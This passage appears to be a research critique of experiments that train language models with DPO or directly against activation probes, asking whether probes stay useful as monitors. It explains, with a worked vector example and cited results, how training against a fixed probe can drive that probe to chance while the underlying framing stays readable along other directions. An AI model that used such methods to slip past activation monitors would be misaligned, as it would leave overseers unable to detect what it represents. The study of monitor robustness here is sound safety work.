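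These numbers are too weak for that conclusion. An AUROC of 0.528 would need about 850 test examples per class to be two standard errors above chance, and the write-up doesn't give the size of the test set. The steady rise over eleven checkpoints is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and share the same test data. The write-up also reports that the improvement was 2.6 times as fast in the second half of training, but its figures show a rise of 0.026 in the first 100 steps and 0.030 in the next 100.

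The original probes don't show a loss of information either. The probe for made-up facts was already at chance before training, so it had no signal on these data for DPO to remove. The original reasoning probe's AUROC of 0.34 is still informative, since reversing its scores would give 0.66. If the same labels apply to both probes, the reversed scores separate the answers better than the fresh probe does.

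The experiment covers one model, and its behavioural tests have only 25 items per task. A success rate of 50% would therefore have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%, so we can't tell whether training made the answers better, worse or merely different.

In the first analysis, the software silently failed to load the fine-tuned weights, so every "checkpoint" was the original model and the probe scores were identical. In a study of framing, the same fault would make it look as though tuning had left the direction unchanged. Checking that the checkpoints give different outputs takes one line of code.

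Wehner and Fritz got clearer results when they applied the same idea to toxicity in Gemma-3-1B. Toxicity stayed easier to detect when a probe chose the preference pairs than when a text classifier did, but 14–15% of replies remained toxic with the probe, compared with 11% with the classifier. They suggest that the model has to preserve whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, though the extra toxic replies may also have made it easier to train fresh probes.

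### Training directly against a probe

When a probe only chooses preference pairs, training doesn't directly reward the model for changing the activations that the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) rewards such changes directly by adding the probe's score to the loss, along with a penalty on drift from the original model. If the probe stays fixed, though, it may be easy to improve the score without removing much of the framing representation.

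In the two-entry model, the gap between sympathetic and condemning prompts is $(4,0)$. Suppose the probe's unit direction is slightly off, at $(0.8,0.6)$. It has an AUROC of 0.988. The smallest change that removes the gap along this direction is

$$(4,0)-3.2\,(0.8,0.6)=(1.44,-1.92)$$

The old probe now performs at chance, but the remaining gap has length 2.4, and a newly trained probe scores 0.955. Training removed only the part of the gap that the old probe measured, so most of the framing is still readable. The same procedure would have erased the whole gap only if the old probe's direction had matched it exactly.

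The paper therefore compares fixed probes with probes that are updated or retrained from scratch after each change to the model. Updating or retraining is meant to keep the training signal informative as the activations change. On the same set of harmful and harmless replies, training against probes gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than DPO or steering, with fewer examples. This result concerns harmful content, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a framing.

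*Routing Subspaces* reports that penalising between one and ten preselected framing directions while fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B did not consistently reduce the final gap in accuracy. The gap was between 0.260 and 0.333, compared with 0.298 without the penalty. The penalised models still learned to respond to the framing, but largely along other directions. Their framing directions had average cosines of only 0.27 to 0.52 with the one from unpenalised training.
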